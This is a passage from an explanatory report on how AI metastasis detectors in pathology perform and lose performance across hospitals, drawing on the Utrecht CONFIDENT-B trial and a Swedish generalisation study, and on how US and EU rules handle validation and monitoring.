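| 1% | 98 | 198 | 2 | 33% |

When 1% of patches contain tumour, two in three alarms are false, even though the detector is just as good as in the first row, which uses the benchmark's even split of tumour and normal patches. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* gives the same warning about its own prostate results, because 109 of its 150 test slides were malignant.

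The example also shows why a loss of sensitivity is harder to notice than a loss of specificity, even though it is more dangerous. If a new scanner cut sensitivity from 98% to 70% in the last row, the detector would raise 268 alarms instead of 296, a fall of about 9%. If specificity fell from 98% to 96% instead, the detector would raise 494 alarms, and pathologists would soon complain.

A pathologist may recognise a false alarm as benign tissue and dismiss it, which takes time. An unsure pathologist may order another stain, which costs about €25 per section in Utrecht and can delay the diagnosis by up to a day. A pathologist who accepts the alarm will assign the patient a higher stage, which may lead to unnecessary treatment. False alarms also take up attention. In the trial by van Dooijeweert and colleagues, pathologists faced about ten outlines per slide and nine slides per specimen.

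### What a pathologist and a second stain catch

That trial, CONFIDENT-B, ran at University Medical Center Utrecht from September 2022 to May 2023 and covered 190 sentinel-node specimens. The laboratory alternated every two weeks between reading with and without a commercial detector made by Visiopharm. Whenever a pathologist found no metastasis on the H&E slides, the laboratory stained neighbouring sections for cytokeratin. The table gives the number of specimens in which each reader found the metastasis on H&E, before the second stain.

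| Largest deposit | Pathologist alone | Pathologist with software | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated tumour cells | 0 of 7 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 18 |
| Micrometastasis | 7 of 14 | 8 of 10 | 23 of 24 |
| Macrometastasis | 12 of 13 | 4 of 4 | 17 of 17 |

The software helped pathologists, but it did better alone than they did with it. This comparison overstates its performance because the last column counts any outline as a detection, including yellow ones, which mark low suspicion and are usually false positives. Assisted pathologists missed two micrometastases. In one, the software had outlined the tumour cells in yellow and orange, but the pathologist overlooked them. The other was in tissue damaged by surgical heat. The second stain revealed both.

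The second stain protected patients against missed tumours but not against false alarms. The laboratory did not stain a specimen once a pathologist had called it positive, so if a pathologist accepted a false alarm, no one would have corrected or counted the error. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues consider such errors highly unlikely, but their study could not measure them. Of 16 Dutch laboratories they surveyed, 12 always use the second stain, usually before anyone reads the H&E slides. In those laboratories, it can also expose false alarms.

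| Workflow | If the software misses a metastasis | If the software flags benign tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist reads whole slides, with the second stain on all cases | Pathologist or stain will probably reveal it | Pathologist or stain will probably reveal it |
| Pathologist reads whole slides, with the stain on negative cases only | Pathologist or stain will probably reveal it | Only the pathologist can reject it |
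| Pathologist checks only outlined areas, with the stain on negative cases | Only the stain can reveal it | Only the pathologist can reject it |
| Pathologist checks only outlined areas, with no stain | Nobody looks for it | Only the pathologist can reject it |

Van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose keeping the stain only for patients who had drug treatment before surgery. They estimate that this would save €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 specimens, compared with €1,500 to €3,500 if laboratories keep staining every negative case. They argue that the software missed no micrometastasis that was visible on the slide, that isolated cells change nothing for patients who had no such treatment, and that even the full set of sections covers only about a tenth of the tissue block. They accept that the policy will eventually miss a micrometastasis.

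The weak point is the gap between 23 of 24 and 8 of 10. Patients depend on what the pathologist reports with the software's help rather than on what the software outlines. Both samples are small, and the interval for the 8 of 10 runs from 44% to 97%.

A laboratory that dropped the stain would also lose its best means of noticing a later decline. At the trial's proportions, a laboratory with 200 specimens a year would see about 25 whose largest deposit was a micrometastasis. If assisted pathologists found 80% of them, they would miss five. If a new scanner made the software useless and the rate fell to the unassisted 50%, they would miss about 13. The laboratory would report about eight fewer positive specimens that year, which is within ordinary year-to-year variation. If it had kept the stain, it would find each of those misses within a day or so.

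### A Dutch detector in a Swedish hospital

CONFIDENT-B took place at one centre, so it can't show how a detector's performance changes between hospitals. Jarkman, Karlberg and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology*. They used a DenseNet detector that Radboud researchers had trained on CAMELYON slides from all five Dutch centres, with random changes to colour, contrast and blur. They ran it on slides from Linköping University Hospital and left out slides with only isolated tumour cells.

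The detector was tested on sentinel nodes, for which it was intended, and on nodes from axillary dissections, in which the surgeon clears the armpit. The AUC is for whole slides. The lesion score is the average share of individual metastases the detector finds at six permitted false-alarm rates, from one per four tumour-free slides to eight per slide. Jarkman and colleagues then retrained the detector on the Dutch and Swedish slides together.

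| Test slides | AUC, original | AUC, retrained | Lesion score, original | Lesion score, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 | 0.969 | – | 0.838 | – |
| Linköping sentinel nodes | 0.929 | 0.972 | 0.744 | 0.774 |
| Linköping axillary nodes | 0.898 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.758 |

The test sets were small, with 68 Swedish slides in all. The drop on sentinel nodes was not statistically significant, but on axillary nodes both the fall in lesion score and the rise in AUC after retraining were.

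The likely causes were differences in the patients and their surgery. About a third of the Swedish test slides came from lobular cancers, against about 12% in CAMELYON16. Excluding the lobular cases, the original detector's AUC was 0.992 on Swedish sentinel nodes, higher than its 0.976 on Dutch ones. On axillary nodes, the lesion score stayed low, at 0.594, even with the lobular cases excluded. The detector also flagged dead fat and reactions to foreign material in these nodes. Both are common after an earlier operation but rare in sentinel nodes. Recolouring the slides would not have fixed either problem, though scanner differences may have contributed.

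On 259 tumour-free axillary slides, the original detector raised 9,088 false alarms, about 35 per slide. Retraining cut that to 327, or 1.3 per slide. The most successful retraining method gave extra weight to benign areas that an earlier version had mistaken for tumour. The improvement may be smaller for new patients, because the 259 slides appear to come from the same 24 patients as the experiment's other tumour-free axillary slides, some of which were used for training.

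Retraining the detector on local data did not remove the need for a pathologist. It missed no positive slides, and it found one micrometastasis that the hospital had overlooked in its report. But it also labelled 18 of 43 negative slides as containing a micrometastasis, which would have given those patients the wrong stage without review.

### How much later evidence there is

Later tests of lymph-node software have not shown how often such drops occur. *AI for pathologists* evaluated a Visiopharm detector on 172 lymph-node slides but excluded those with artefacts, dead tissue or poor staining, the slides where a change of laboratory is most likely to cause trouble. The Swedish slides, by contrast, came straight from a clinical archive. Budginaite, Magee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 73 studies of AI on lymph nodes in *Computational methods for metastasis detection in lymph nodes*. Of these,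 26 used CAMELYON16 and 32 used private collections, so outsiders can rarely check a result on independent public slides.

Few medical AI products of any kind have prospective evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked 34 of the devices cleared in the United States by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial. Three had results on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

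Failures at a new hospital usually show up in studies, where researchers already have the correct answers. *Breast Cancer Hormone Receptor Status Determination from H&E-Stained Biopsy Images* describes a classifier that predicted the HER2 status of breast tumours no better than chance (AUC 0.4955) at a Japanese hospital. The same failure in routine care could leave no record, so known incidents in clinical use are a poor guide to how many have happened.

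### What the United States requires

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates tumour detectors as medical devices. Its rule for software that helps pathologists read digital slides, 21 CFR 864.3750, requires the maker to measure how results vary between scanners and between sites. The maker must also compare pathologists' readings with and without the software on cases that represent the intended patients. The rule sets no minimum number of hospitals and does not require the maker to test the product at each customer's laboratory.

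Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can describe planned changes in its original application, along with how it will test them and an assessment of their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan can cover updates for individual sites, so a maker could in principle get advance permission for the kind of local retraining that Jarkman and colleagues carried out.

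Once a device is on sale, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to it, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. This system depends on somebody noticing the error, and it does not generally require anyone to measure a detector's sensitivity at each hospital. The FDA plans to finalise more detailed guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, but the document is on its B-list, for publication as resources allow.

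The FDA is also looking for ways to measure how AI devices perform in use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI, a non-profit that assesses medical technology, has an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate these devices in hospitals over time. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract in November 2026 but gave no timetable. ECRI's network for reporting device problems now also covers AI products and has begun to receive reports about them.

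Wang and Odabachian note that laboratories operating under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, the US federal rules on laboratory quality, must ensure that digital pathology workflows meet standards for test validation, quality control and staff qualifications. These rules are probably the closest US law comes to requiring local validation, but they do not specify how many metastases of each size a laboratory should test.

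### What the European Union requires

In the EU, software that detects cancer on tissue slides falls under the regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices, and an independent body must assess it before sale. The maker must show that the product performs as intended for its target patients, and must then keep collecting performance data, update its evaluation and report serious incidents. The Visiopharm detector in the Utrecht trial was certified under this regulation. The law does not require testing such software at a fixed number of hospitals.

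The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI devices that need this independent assessment. Training and test data must reflect the setting where customers will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. Makers must monitor performance throughout the system's life. Hospitals must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, and suspend it and alert the maker if they have reason to think it poses a risk. If a system keeps learning after sale, the Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the maker specified at the first one.

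These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act partly because technical standards were late. The high-risk rules for regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). One of the late standards, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

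A detector on the market before August 2028 will come under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit AI Act requirements where device law already gives equal protection. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would, if adopted, simplify the rules for medical and diagnostic devices.

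### The maker, the hospital and the model behind a prompt

When a product is used as its label describes, the maker is responsible for its design, evidence and updates, and the hospital is responsible for using it properly. A drop in performance at one hospital is not clearly the responsibility of either. The maker may not have access to that hospital's slides and final diagnoses, and the hospital may not know which slides the maker tested. Schabacker wants suppliers to publish something like a nutrition label, so that hospitals can compare their own patients with those in the evidence.

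He also wants hospitals to settle, before they introduce the software, who has the authority to overrule a single result, suspend the tool for a whole department and decide when it is safe to use again. He thinks requiring a clinician to look at each image is not enough, because a brief glance doesn't show how often reviewers catch serious errors. The overlooked outline in Utrecht supports him, especially as the reviewers there were expert breast pathologists who knew they were in a trial.

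A hospital that retrains a detector, or trains a linear probe on a foundation model for clinical use, takes on responsibility close to the maker's. EU device law allows health institutions to make diagnostic devices for their own use under certain conditions, including quality management and documentation. In 2025, a US federal court struck down an FDA rule that would have extended device regulation to tests that laboratories develop themselves. It is less clear how far that ruling applies to image-analysis software.

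General-purpose models also raise the question of who must look for a drop, because their developers may not intend any medical use. Device law classifies software by its intended purpose, so a company that sells such a model with prompts for finding metastases is offering a medical device, whoever trained the model. If a pathologist types the prompts into a general model, no company has promised that it can find metastases. Under the AI Act, an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, so the hospital could become responsible for testing it. The prompt is then part of the device, and rewording it could change the device's performance.

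US policy on some of these models is still open. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for views on risk, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposed framework considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. The FDA paper is relevant to models that generate text, such as MedGemma. PathGen-CLIP is not generative, so it may fall outside the framework, although it too is a general model used through prompts.

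### Should every hospital have to test first?

The main argument for mandatory local validation is that a model's results elsewhere do not predict its results at a particular hospital. PathGen-CLIP's AUC fell at one Dutch hospital and rose at another. The Radboud detector was trained on data from five centres but still performed poorly on axillary nodes in Linköping, for reasons its developers could hardly have found in CAMELYON's sentinel nodes. Only the hospital has its own slides and final diagnoses. Laboratories also already validate other tests before using them on patients.

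Opponents can point to the cost of testing and the weakness of small tests. Finding enough positive slides to measure sensitivity well could require labelling about 1,000 slides, which may be too many for a small laboratory. A smaller test could wrongly reassure it. In Linköping, the 95% interval for the original detector's AUC on sentinel nodes ran from 0.800 to 0.998, consistent with either a poor detector or an almost perfect one. A test before installation also can't detect a problem that begins a year later, when the laboratory changes its stain. Delay can also harm patients, since unassisted pathologists in Utrecht found only half of the micrometastases on H&E.

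Laboratories can share some of the work. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues suggest that other laboratories send a series of digital slides to Utrecht, where the detector already runs, before deciding whether to buy it. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, offer a way to screen models without new labels. They recoloured labelled slides from 738 patients with colorectal cancer to imitate four staining conditions, then ran 306 classifiers that predict a genetic feature of the tumours. Each classifier's AUC varied across the conditions by between 0.007 and 0.079. Classifiers with a higher AUC were only slightly steadier, so AUC alone would not have identified the robust ones. A hospital can use this approach to check for problems with its stain, but not with lobular cancers or scarred nodes.

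These objections apply more to requiring the same demanding test of every hospital than to local testing itself. A small test can still reveal a large drop in performance, and a laboratory that stains every negative case can collect the labels for continued checks as part of its normal work. A modest test before installation and regular comparison afterwards would add little work there. A laboratory that wants to drop the stain, or to let pathologists skip areas the software has not outlined, gives up the safeguards that would reveal a drop in performance. It should have to measure sensitivity to micrometastases on its own slides first, and keep staining a random sample of negative cases afterwards.
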